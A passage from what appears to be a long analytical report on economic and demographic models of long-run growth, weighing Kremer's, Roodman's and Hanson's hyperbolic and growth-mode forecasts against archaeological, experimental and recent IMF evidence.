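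The densities are a more demanding test, and the model does only moderately well. It correctly predicts that the populations of Australia and Tasmania would barely change in 11,500 years, because small populations grow extremely slowly on a hyperbola. But it predicts less than a sixth of the actual density of the Americas. McEvedy and Jones's figure for the Americas is at the low end of published estimates, and a higher estimate would widen the gap. Kremer can raise the predicted density to about 0.2 by starting with more people in 10,000 BCE and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region.

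The Old World figure has a worse problem. To reach 4.85 people per square kilometre by 1500, the model needs a coefficient of 3.35, over six times the one from Kremer's regression. With 407 million people, that implies growth of 1.4% a year in 1500 and an infinite population some 73 years later. The world's population was growing at about 0.25% a year. The coefficient that fits the regional densities therefore greatly overstates the growth rate, so the comparison supports the ordering of the regions much more than it supports the equation.

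Even the ordering has other possible explanations. Bigger landmasses have more climates and wild species. Jared Diamond, whose work on Tasmania Kremer cites, later argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* that Eurasia's lead owed much to its plants and animals. Of the fourteen species of large mammal that people domesticated before the twentieth century, thirteen came from Eurasia and North Africa. More than half of Australia is desert. If good farming species came with land area, the Old World would have pulled ahead even if its inhabitants were no more inventive. The 1 in 120 figure rules out only pure chance, not these other advantages of size. Flinders Island adds little evidence, because a few hundred people can die out from drought or bad luck whatever their rate of invention.

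The Malthusian half of the model has firmer support than the link from population back to technology, which is doubtful. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries before industrialisation and found that better technology and more productive land led to denser populations but not to significantly richer ones.

### Tools, islands and paper planes

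Anthropologists have tested that link on much smaller societies. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023) gives two reasons why a large group may have better technology. The group contains more potential inventors, and it is less likely to lose a skill because more people know it. Kremer's simple model includes only the first reason.

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, modelled the second in 2004 to explain why Tasmanians lost complex tools. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last. Most do worse and a few, by luck, do better. In a large population somebody usually equals or surpasses that person, but in a small one even the best learner often falls short, so the skill decays over the generations. Henrich argued that this happened in Tasmania after the sea separated it from the mainland.

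Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticised both the model and the Tasmanian example. In simulations, the effect of population disappears if people learn only from a parent or copy whatever is most common, and in small societies children do learn mainly from their parents. Bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, all harder to make. This is a strong objection to the claim that Tasmania lost complex skills, but a weaker one to Kremer's argument, which mainly requires that Tasmania invented less than the mainland did.

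The best-known evidence for a population effect comes from the Pacific. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten island groups around the time of early European contact, counting the tools and the parts in each tool. In two examples given by the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1 and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. Islands with more people had more tools and more complicated ones.

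Ten cases from one ocean are a small sample. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, ran the same test on 40 farming and herding groups from five parts of the world. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the number of parts, and allowing for rainfall and temperature made no difference. An earlier study by Collard's team, of 20 hunter-gatherer groups, had found no effect of population. Perhaps hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on the risk of going hungry, or perhaps population matters only above about 12,000 people, the size of the largest hunter-gatherer group in the sample. Mobility is another possible explanation, since the anthropologist Dwight Read, in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012), found that hunter-gatherers'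 tools varied with risk and with how often people moved camp.

Collard was also one of the critics in 2016. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population alongside at least one rival explanation. Only two, both of food-producing peoples, found that population mattered. Supporters of the hypothesis replied that the critics had left out other findings, including some that link population to rates of innovation.

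Even when studies find that larger populations have better technology, a correlation at one moment can't show which came first. In a Malthusian economy, which Kremer's own theory assumes, better tools feed more people, so groups with better tools should be larger whether or not larger groups invent more. Comparing islands helps a little, because an island's size limits how many people it can hold, but farming and fishing methods still affect that limit.

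Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the size of the group. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015), students played a computer game in which they combined simple items into tools and used the tools to build a totem pole. Players could see and freely copy one another's recipes, so ideas in the game were non-rival. In 45 minutes, 18% of people playing alone built a totem, compared with 70% of groups of three and 87% of groups of six. Average scores were 181, 774 and 1,461, respectively. Six players split into three partly connected pairs did about as well as six who shared everything, probably because the pairs explored different combinations. The quality of the players also mattered. Groups of six computer programs making random combinations averaged 99, well below the average for people playing alone.

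*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes another positive result, from an experiment by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues. Learners who could observe five people from the previous round made much more progress on tasks such as tying complex knots than learners who could observe only one.

In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Fay, De Kleine and colleagues reported the opposite result from an experiment in which 543 students built paper planes. Each student built a plane after studying those of one, two or four people in the previous round. Over eight rounds, the average flight got 1.21 metres longer when students saw one earlier plane, 0.22 metres longer when they saw two and 0.23 metres shorter when they saw four. The best plane in the larger groups was better at the start, but members of those groups copied less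 accurately, perhaps because they had too much to remember. They had to look at every plane they were shown, whereas people in Muthukrishna's experiment could pick out the most successful example. In a reply to a critic, Fay and colleagues explained that they had deliberately excluded cues such as prestige, which might help members of a large group find the best examples to copy.

More people seem to help when good ideas are easy to recognise and copy. Writing, markets and schools make that easier, so the link may well be stronger in large societies than in small bands. We can't tell from these experiments whether doubling a population of millions doubles the rate of invention, as it would in Kremer's simple model if B were 1.

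### Inventions made from older inventions

Another explanation for acceleration doesn't require population growth. Most inventions combine existing ones, and the economist Brian Arthur suggested that invention therefore speeds up as the stock of inventions grows. N inventions form about N²/2 possible pairs. If a fixed share of these pairs yields something new each year, the number added is proportional to N², so the growth rate is proportional to N, which is again hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1.

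Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, asked what happens when inventions become obsolete. In their first model each new invention draws on k earlier ones, and a number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how quickly old inventions fall out of use. In the report's notation their result is

B = k(1 − γ) − 1

There is a singularity when k is greater than 1/(1 − γ). For pairs, k is 2, so this requires γ to be below 0.5. With no obsolescence, B is 1, growth is exactly exponential when γ is 0.5, and the growth rate falls as inventions accumulate when γ is above 0.5.

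In this first model, old inventions become less useful but never quite useless, so they all still contribute something. In the second model, inventors practically stop using an invention once enough newer ones have superseded it. The usable stock then stops growing, so the same number of inventions arrives every year. The total grows linearly and there is no singularity, however many ingredients each invention needs. But the early part of the curve is close to a hyperbola, because at first no invention is old enough to drop out. A forecast based only on that part would wrongly predict a singularity.

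US patent data don't clearly support one version. Solé and colleagues found three phases between 1835 and 2010, in which growth was roughly exponential, then slower than exponential, then hyperbolic. The last phase points to a singularity in 2027, but they caution that choosing the years is difficult and that patent office policy affected the numbers. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) fits an ordinary exponential to patents since 1900.

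The most explosive models count combinations of every size. Ten objects have 1,023 possible combinations, including each object alone. If 1% of these work, they add about ten new objects, for a total of twenty. Twenty objects have more than a million combinations, so the next step adds about 10,000 objects. The number added in the step after that has more than 3,000 digits. This is a simple case of the "TAP equation", named after the theory of the adjacent possible, which holds that what already exists determines what can come next.

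However large these numbers get, each step adds a finite amount, so the total is finite at every date. It can reach infinity only if time is continuous. *The TAP equation* (2022) treats the missing infinity as an artefact of modelling time in steps. Bellina and colleagues argue instead that real systems consist of separate objects and events, so the singularity is an artefact of the continuous equation. They have the better argument about infinity, since making and testing an invention always takes some time, but this doesn't make the growth any less explosive.

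A bigger weakness of these models is that they count possible combinations, but somebody has to try them. In Derex and Boyd's game, the six starting items allowed 209 combinations. On their first attempt, 60 people playing alone tried only 20 different combinations, and none worked. After four discoveries there were 1,000 combinations, but a player could still test only one at a time. If the number of people searching is the limit, invention depends on population, as in Kremer's model.

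The two explanations' predictions differ most when population growth slows. If the stock of inventions alone set the pace, progress should have kept accelerating through the twentieth century, when that stock was larger than ever. Kremer notes that growth in income per person rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century, and by at most another 1.5 percentage points in the twentieth. This is hard to explain if inventions multiply freely by combination, but much easier if only a limited number of people are looking for them.

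## Roodman's model of world output since 10,000 BCE

Kremer's feedback loop depends on population size. But a richer society can also spend more on schooling, tools and research per person, so Roodman fitted his curve to GWP, which he considers a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. His 2020 study makes the most careful statistical case for a single curve from 10,000 BCE to the present, although the curve fails one of the study's own tests.

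Roodman also had a technical reason for choosing output. The growth equation treats a quantity as the source of its own growth. This suits output, because people reinvest part of it in the things that produced it. It suits population less well, because people need food, tools and knowledge to multiply. When Roodman fitted the same model to population, the exponent B was 0.56, almost the same as for GWP, but the median date of the singularity was much later, 2175, probably because the population figures include the recent fall in birth rates. The model fits income per person much worse. A simulated history that starts from the income per person of 10,000 BCE typically reaches infinity by about 6800 BCE.

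### Shocks that affect later growth

When growth depends on size, a plague or war that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. Suppose B is 0.55 and a plague destroys a quarter of world output 1,000 years before the singularity. The growth rate drops by about 15%, which delays the singularity by some 170 years. A lucky early invention speeds up later growth and brings the singularity closer.

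Kremer's regressions predict growth in each period from the population at its start and treat whatever is left over as a separate error. Roodman points out that this is inconsistent across periods of different lengths. If the rule holds for every five-year period, applying it twice gives a different rule for ten years, because an error in the first five years changes the starting point for the next five. This matters for a series whose first two figures are 5,000 years apart and whose last two are nine years apart.

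Roodman borrowed a method from finance, where economists use equations with continuous random shocks to price share options. He tested it on simulated histories for which he knew the true B, and its estimates scattered a little over a third as widely as those from Kremer's method.

### The equation

With Y for GWP, the model is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2)·dW

Here dY is the change in output over a very short time dt. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, which has three parts. The first, s·Y^B, is the ordinary growth equation. The second, δ, is a constant yearly gain or loss that doesn't depend on the size of output, and a negative δ represents wear and forgetting. The third is random, where dW is one step of a continuous random walk whose steps are independent and equally likely to go up or down. The constant σ sets the size of these shocks. They partly cancel, so over a century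 they typically add up to ten times a single year's shock rather than a hundred.

With output in billions of 1990 dollars, the estimates are s = 0.000147, B = 0.552, δ = −0.0000337 and σ = 0.00457. They give growth of about 0.016% a year at the output level of 10,000 BCE, with typical yearly shocks of half a percentage point, and about 7% a year at the output level of 2019, with typical shocks of ten percentage points. The loss given by δ, about 0.003% a year, is far too small for the depreciation of buildings or machines, but Roodman suggests that it makes sense if the stock that matters in the long run is ideas.

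Roodman chose the power 1 + B/2 in the random term because it lets him solve the equation exactly. With shocks, Y^(−B) fluctuates as it falls to zero, where output is infinite, instead of falling in a straight line. He warns that this convenient choice may misstate how random economic history has been.

Because δ is negative, a very small economy loses more each year than it gains. Gains and losses balance at an output of about $69 million a year, far below the $1.6 billion of 10,000 BCE. A long run of bad luck could still push an economy below that level, so some simulated histories never take off. Roodman hoped this would soften the paradox of the singularity by making infinite output possible but not inevitable.

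### The median date of 2047

The random term made almost no difference to the paradox. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and a statistical test overwhelmingly rejected plain exponential growth. Almost every simulated history starting in 10,000 BCE reaches infinity, with a median date of 1527. For simulations starting in 2019, the median date is 2047 and the chance of never reaching infinity is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The actual GWP figures stay mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories, which is a close fit, though Roodman had chosen the constants to match those same figures.

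The early date depends on the 7% growth rate. With growth at just over 7% and B at 0.55, the formula for the waiting time gives about 25 years, and the random term adds about three. The world economy grew by only about 3% in 2019, but the equation calculates growth from the level of output and does not use recent growth rates. The earlier example with a 61-year wait started from 3% growth. For the equation to give 3% at 2019's output, s would have to be less than half its fitted value, and the curve would then fit earlier history badly.

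Roodman gives a 95% range of 16 years either side of 2047, which allows for error in estimating the model's constants. Even if the constants were exactly right, chance events would spread the dates, and output would reach infinity between 2039 and 2059 in about nine histories in ten. Different reasonable choices about the data also move the median.

| Data | B | Median singularity |
|---|---|---|
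| GWP from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, with every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |

Using every year after 1950 moves the date by 26 years, well outside the stated range. Roodman mildly prefers one figure per decade, because output may tend to return to its trend after a boom or a recession. The model doesn't allow for this, so yearly data could make B look too low. Errors in the ancient figures matter less. When he multiplied the earliest figures by 2.7 and later ones by progressively less, the date moved to 2043. Dividing by the same amounts moved it to 2050.

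The last row of the table shows that the predicted singularity came only three years closer between 2000 and 2019. The model puts it 31 years away when fitted to data up to 2000, and 28 years away when fitted to data up to 2019.

In the million-year version with yearly data after 1950, the constants give a 98% chance that an economy as small as that of 1 million BCE never takes off. Humanity may have been lucky, and only the descendants of a lucky species could do the calculation. Roodman also considers a simpler explanation, that the model is incomplete and the same constants cannot apply before and after language developed.

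Roodman acknowledges that these ranges don't account for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form. This matters most for the figure of 1 in 10⁶⁹, because even a 1% chance that the equation won't describe the future is far larger than that. One reason for doubt is that a model with one variable can't represent the end of the Malthusian economy, when extra output began to raise incomes. Another is that the statistical test compared the hyperbola with only a single exponential. Roodman has debated with Garfinkel whether several exponentials in succession would do as well.

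### Output in 1820 and since 1990

To find out whether the industrial revolution was a fluctuation around the curve, Roodman refitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths from there to 1820. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He did the same for 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, each time using only earlier data.

If the model were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, in no particular order. Instead, 1820, 1870 and 1913 are all above the 90th percentile, although the fits for 1870 and 1913 already included some of the industrial revolution's rapid growth. The chance that any given three results would all be that high is 1 in 1,000. The last four results, from 1990 onwards, are all low. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier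 than earlier history would suggest.

This is strong evidence against a single curve with fixed constants. The errors have a pattern, since growth first rose more suddenly than the hyperbola predicts and then stopped rising. More figures from the distant past couldn't remove that pattern, because it appears in the two centuries with the best data.

Since 2019, world output has grown much more slowly than it would on a hyperbolic path. Roodman extended his series to recent years with growth rates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), so later IMF figures are a fair comparison. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025) puts world growth at −2.7% in 2020, 6.6% in 2021, and 3.8%, 3.5% and 3.3% in the next three years. Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026) gives 3.5% for 2025 and a forecast of 3.1% for 2026. Together, these figures put output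 in 2026 about 23% above its 2019 level. On a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2047, output in 2026 would be about 68% above its 2019 level and growing at 8.6% a year, and it would have passed the 23% mark in 2022. The pandemic accounts for little of the gap, since seven years of growth at 3.5% would have added only 27%.

The shortfall isn't conclusive evidence against the model, because the model's random shocks are so large that about one in six simulated histories would be at least this far behind after seven years. But shocks that large are hard to reconcile with observed growth. If growth averaged 7% with typical shocks of ten percentage points, it would be below −3% or above 17% in about one year out of three. World growth has been between 3.0% and 3.8% in every year since 2017 except 2020 and 2021.

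### Why Solow's economy settles down

Roodman still thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the curve, partly because it follows from a small change to the standard economic theory of growth. The economist Robert Solow developed the standard model in the 1950s. In a common version, output depends on labour, capital (such as buildings and machines), human capital (people's skills) and technology. People consume most of the output and invest the rest in capital and skills, both of which wear out.

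In Solow's model, the economy settles into a constant growth rate because labour and technology grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output. If capital grows faster than output for a while, there is less output, and so less new investment, for each existing machine, but machines wear out as fast as before. Capital growth therefore slows until it matches output growth. If capital grows more slowly than output, the opposite happens. Economists call the result the steady state, and its growth rate depends only on labour and technology. Roodman compares technology to an anchor dragging along the seabed, too light to hold the ship but heavy enough to limit its speed.

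The steady state matched the fairly steady growth of income per person in industrial countries over a century. But Solow had assumed that technology grew at a constant rate without explaining why. Richer societies spend more on research, so Roodman let output feed back into technology and labour in the same way as into capital and skills.

In his numerical example, an economy starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to add one unit of each input, which doubles them all. Doubling labour, capital and skills is like adding a second copy of the world economy, so output doubles. Doubling technology doubles output again, to 4. Investment is also four times as large, so in the next generation each input gains four units and rises from 2 to 6. Output is then 6 × 6 = 36. Another generation under the same rule takes each input to 42 and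 output to 1,764.

Output therefore grows 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have grown exponentially, from 1 to 2, 4 and then 8. The full example can't reach a steady state because output always grows faster than any single input. Investment keeps rising relative to the existing stock of each input, so the inputs grow faster and faster. In continuous time, each input's growth rate is proportional to its own size, which is the square root of output. Output therefore follows a hyperbola with a B of 0.5, close to the 0.55 that Roodman estimated from history.

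In the example, a given investment always produces the same amount of new technology. In Roodman's fuller model, it can produce less as technology advances. With the shares he gives to each input, growth still accelerates unless each doubling of technology cuts the amount produced to less than 1/512 of its previous level. US data for 1930 to 2015, which he adapted from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, suggest that each doubling cuts it to about an eighth.

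That large margin depends on extra output also producing extra people. Holding population fixed in the same equations raises the limit from 1/512 to about a third. An eighth is below that, so growth would no longer accelerate. This is a serious weakness in using the model to project today's economy forward, because people in rich countries have fewer children than their poorer ancestors did.

### Collapse, and the meaning of infinity

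Roodman also simulated the full set of equations from a primitive start, with plenty of people but little technology, capital or skill. Population fell at first, the economy barely changed for centuries, and then output accelerated to infinity around 1800. He had picked the starting values to produce that date, so the model did not predict it. The result was sensitive to those values. When he started with 0.3% less technology, capital and skill, the economy never took off and slowly decayed.

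Those runs held natural resources constant. In another run, he let resources regrow by 0.1% a year while production used them up. The stock of resources grew at first, which brought the takeoff forward by about a thousand years. But the booming economy then consumed resources much faster than they regrew, and when they ran out, output fell to zero.

The collapse is complete partly because of how the equations are set up. They multiply the inputs together, so no amount of technology can make up for having no resources. In the model, people also keep using resources in the same proportion to output, however scarce resources become. Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic, but he uses it to argue that the impossibility of infinite output isn't a good enough reason to reject every model with accelerating growth, since some of these models can match the past without leading to infinite output.

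Roodman interprets the singularity as a sign of instability. Real inventions take time to spread, which rules out infinite output but not an enormous increase. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of such an increase. Energy and natural resources might limit growth or reverse it. He writes that world output "might someday spike or plunge", or follow some more complicated path.

Starting from world output in 2019, the equation fitted to historical data makes a rise to infinity almost certain. The plunge comes from a simulation with illustrative numbers, not from the historical fit. Growth in recent decades has been steadier than either possibility would suggest.

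Roodman replies that economists can explain the long acceleration more easily than the steady growth that followed. Jones proposed steady population growth as the most plausible source of steady economic growth. But income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth there has fallen from 2.9% a year to 0.7%. Roodman argues that without a better explanation, it is hard to rule out that the steady growth is a temporary departure from the hyperbola, lasting a century or two.

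## The view that history moved in separate revolutions

World output rose more suddenly in the nineteenth century than Roodman's curve allows, and since 1990 it has grown more steadily than the curve predicts. An economy that jumped from one roughly constant growth rate to another would produce both errors. In the growth equation g = s·y^B for such an economy, B is zero most of the time and a few changes raise s.

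The main evidence for this view is that growth within each era accelerated much less than a hyperbola requires. In Kremer's figures, population growth sped up far less during the farming era than his model requires. In the industrial era, income per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady rate for two centuries, while the economy has become hundreds of times larger.

Hanson, the economist who did most to develop the idea, gives a reason why steady growth might be normal. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he describes two opposing effects. People try the easiest and most valuable innovations first, which slows growth, but they also find new ones more easily as the world gets richer and tools improve, which speeds it up. Hanson thinks the two effects roughly cancel out, but he infers this from the steady growth itself, so it isn't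 independent evidence.

He has a better argument for why the exceptions should be rare. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, he explains that an economy has so many parts that even a spectacular improvement in one of them adds little to the total. Fire, writing and computers did not change the basic growth rate of their eras. Only an innovation that affected nearly everything could change that rate.

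### Hanson's three modes

Hanson turned the idea into a model in 1998 and revised it in 2000. He used 54 figures for world output over two million years, most of them from De Long. Before 10,000 BCE, he substituted two population estimates that draw on genetic evidence: about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE.

The first version of the model adds up several exponentials, as if separate economies were growing side by side, each at its own constant rate. The fastest one starts too small to notice and eventually outgrows the rest, so the total's growth rate rises from one level to the next. Farming could therefore exist for millennia before it had much effect on world growth.

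A plain sum switches too abruptly to match the industrial revolution. To get a good fit, Hanson needed a fourth exponential between farming and industry, which doesn't correspond to any obvious era. He therefore tried another way to combine the modes, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a sets how sharp the change is. When a is 1, output is the sum of the two modes. When a is very large, output equals whichever mode is larger, so the switch is instant. As a approaches zero, the change takes longer. The modes mostly replace each other when a is above 1, as farmers and hunters do when they compete for land, and help each other when a is below 1, as when better farming frees workers for factories.

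| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Becomes largest | Doubling time, CES | Becomes largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| (no clear meaning) | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. In the CES formula, the total growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, so these values determine how long each change lasts. Farming's weight takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, and industry's takes about 430 years. The change to farming lasts about 1% of the hunting economy's doubling time, while the change to industry lasts about half of the farming economy's doubling time, which is why Hanson calls the first change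 sharp and the second smooth.

The average error was 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES formula, compared with 10% for Hanson's best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But the sum and the CES formula each have eight adjustable constants, while a simple hyperbola has three, so one would expect them to fit more closely.

Growth since 2000 is a fairer test, and the CES version, which Hanson prefers, does badly on it. With his constants, it predicts that world output should now be growing at nearly 6% a year, rising toward 11%. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson puts the average doubling time since 1980 at 24 years, or about 2.9% growth a year. De Long's allowance for new goods raises estimated growth since 1800 by only about 0.7 percentage points a year. The industrial mode has settled at a much slower pace than Hanson fitted.

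### Predicting a fourth mode

To predict the next mode, Hanson assumed it would resemble earlier ones in how much faster it grows than its predecessor and in how many times output doubles before the next change.

In the CES version, the doubling time halved 7.9 times between hunting and farming and 7.2 times between farming and industry. For a third case, Hanson compared hunting with the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years, and got 7.3 halvings. Halving the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years that many times gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If such a mode first became noticeable in 2041, the economy would grow by a larger factor in the next six years than it had in the previous two million.

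The date is much less definite. Output doubled 8.9 times because of hunting and 7.6 times because of farming. If industry had lasted for as many doublings, it would have ended in 1996 or 1976. Hanson also counted doublings by how much each mode itself grew while it was the largest, which gave 2067 and 2075. Comparisons with brain growth give 2072 or 2120, depending on the method. The plain sum gives dates from 1963 to 2162, and doubling times from 18 days to four years.

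Hanson checked the method by refitting both versions to data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold growth in his series. The CES version predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the change to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that the model estimates growth rates better than dates. However, data up to 1900 already include more than a century of industrialisation. Someone fitting the model in 1700 would have had almost no information about the industrial growth rate, just as we have almost none about the growth rate of a fourth mode.

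Even the growth rates of past modes are uncertain. The hunting rate depends on three population estimates spread over two million years. *WEEK 2* (DeLong 2026), graduate course notes by the economist whose series Hanson used, starts instead with 10,000 foragers about 75,000 years ago. To reach 4 million by 10,000 BCE, they would have had to double about every 7,300 years. Farming would then have sped up growth about 8-fold instead of Hanson's 250-fold. An 8-fold jump from Hanson's industrial rate gives a new doubling time of about nine months. Changing this one starting point therefore makes the new doubling time about thirty times as long as the 1.3 weeks Hanson got from the same jump, though growth would still be explosive.

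Hanson's forecast also varied between versions, though no new revolution had occurred between them. Hanson (1998), *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list, gave a next doubling time of one month to four years. The revision of May 2000 gave weeks, and the abstract of another version says that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. The 2008 article gives a week to a month, based on today's 15-year doubling time speeding up between 60-fold and 250-fold, but those figures give three weeks to three months.

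Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this century may be the most important in history, accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess. But he concedes in the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth* that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern. Two changes of growth mode are too few to distinguish a pattern from a coincidence.

### Was farming a tipping point?

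Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, count at least eleven regions where people domesticated plants or animals independently, mostly between 12,000 and 9,000 years ago or between 7,000 and 4,000 years ago. People on different continents took up farming without contact, so it is unlikely to have begun by accident.

The eleven cases share a cause, though. According to *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, the climate became warmer, wetter and steadier, and the air held more carbon dioxide, all of which helped crops. Modern humans had lived through some 200,000 years of mostly harsher conditions without taking up farming. Farming therefore looks likely once the climate allowed it, but its timing may have depended on the climate rather than on the size of the human economy.

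The change was slow. Wild wheat scatters its seeds when ripe, but domestic wheat holds on to them until someone threshes it. People who cut the stalks with sickles collected more seed from plants that held on, and so bred the new type, probably without meaning to. Larson and colleagues report that the change took 2,000 to 4,000 years in wheat, barley and rice. Other crops may have changed faster, because farmers could pick out the best plants one by one. One species of squash had lost its bitterness within 800 years of the first evidence of its domestication. *Between domestication and civilization* reports that cereals and pulses were fully domestic in western Asia by about 7000 BCE, and that cereals were fully domestic in China by about 4000 BCE.

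The theory of growth modes depends on whether farming caused a lasting increase in the growth rate, and archaeologists disagree about this. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bone and other remains that can be radiocarbon-dated, so the number of dates from each period gives a rough measure of population. In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly used 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. The population there grew by 0.041% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago. European populations that were farming or adopting farming grew at about the same rate.

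This is a serious problem for Hanson's model. The American foragers grew by about 0.04% a year, which is about 130 times the rate of his hunting mode (0.0003%) and about half the rate of his farming mode. Foragers can't have grown this fast throughout prehistory, since world population would then have been only a handful of people 50,000 years ago. Growth must have sped up at some point, but perhaps when people spread into new lands or the ice age ended, and not because of farming.

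Other evidence does show faster growth among early farmers. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compared radiocarbon dates with the share of cemetery skeletons that belonged to young people, which rises when birth rates are high. Both measures rose after farming arrived. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, population growth changed markedly about 100 years after rice farming began, according to *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*.

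The two sets of findings are compatible if the booms were short. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* describes a boom in most regions after the first farmers arrived, then a decline within a few hundred years. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* estimates that the boom began about 8,100 years ago and peaked 600 years later. Zahid and colleagues measured growth over thousands of years, which averages out such swings. They calculate that raising the number of births per woman from 4.11 to 4.15 would double the growth rate to 0.08% a year. Cemetery evidence suggests that early farmers had about two more births per woman than foragers, so deaths must soon have risen almost as much.

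A temporary boom adds people without lastingly raising the growth rate, so it isn't a tipping point in the sense used here. A lasting change may have come later. *Global population* finds that world population grew by 0.011% a year from 10,000 BCE to about 4800 BCE and by 0.067% a year over the next four thousand years. The date of this sixfold jump agrees with Hanson's, but its size does not. Both series also rely on much the same educated guesses about ancient population, so their agreement on the date is weak evidence for it.

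Farming seldom made people better off, whatever its effect on population. Skeletons from the transition to farming are usually shorter and show more bone disease, though *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* mentions some populations whose height didn't fall. Early farmers ate a narrower range of foods, ran a greater risk of famine and caught more infections in their settled villages. This is expected in a Malthusian economy, so a revolution in total output can bring no noticeable benefit to the people who cause it, and can even harm them.

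### How fast industry changed growth

The evidence for a lasting change is much better for industry. Nicholas Crafts, an economic historian, estimated in 1985 that British output grew by about 0.7% a year between 1700 and 1780, 1.3% between 1780 and 1801, and 2.0% between 1801 and 1831. Growth nearly tripled within two generations and never returned to its old level for long. At first, much of the extra output went to a growing population, and output per person was still rising by only about 0.5% a year between 1801 and 1831.

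World growth took longer to change. Maddison's estimates give 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, 0.9% between 1820 and 1870, 2.1% between 1870 and 1913, and 4.9% between 1950 and 1973. One reason is that countries industrialised at different dates. If each country's growth jumps at a different time, say Britain's in 1800, Germany's in 1850 and China's in 1980, the world total accelerates smoothly.

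This weakens an objection in *The Postulate of the Three Regimes of Economic Growth Contradicted by Data* (2016), which argues that Maddison's figures for the world and its regions followed smooth hyperbolas until growth slowed, with no take-off. Regional totals also combine early and late industrialisers. Because Maddison's figures cover few dates before 1820, a curve drawn through them will look smooth even if the real change was abrupt.

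Growth within each step needn't be exponential, either. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) rises by about the same amount each year rather than the same percentage. That yearly amount changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. Between those dates, productivity's growth rate would slowly fall. Philippon's first break is close to the one Yakovenko found in population, but counting Philippon's breaks as revolutions gives a different number from Hanson's.

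### Why industry began, and whether it had to

The economist Oded Galor built unified growth theory to explain stagnation, take-off and modern growth with a single set of equations. It starts from Kremer's loop, in which a larger population improves technology faster. At first, extra output only supports more people. But as technology changes more quickly, education becomes more useful, because educated people cope better with new methods. Eventually the benefit is large enough that parents have fewer children and school them longer. Educated workers improve technology faster still, and since families are now smaller, the gains raise income per person.

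Galor divides history into a Malthusian regime, a post-Malthusian one in which population and income both rise, and one of sustained growth. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015), which rejects this scheme, reports that he dates the middle regime to roughly 1750 to 1850 in developed regions. In Galor's theory, a smooth process produces the tipping point. Population and technology rise slowly for millennia with almost no effect on incomes, then cross a threshold. The theory holds that the take-off was inevitable, though geography and other local conditions affected where it came first.

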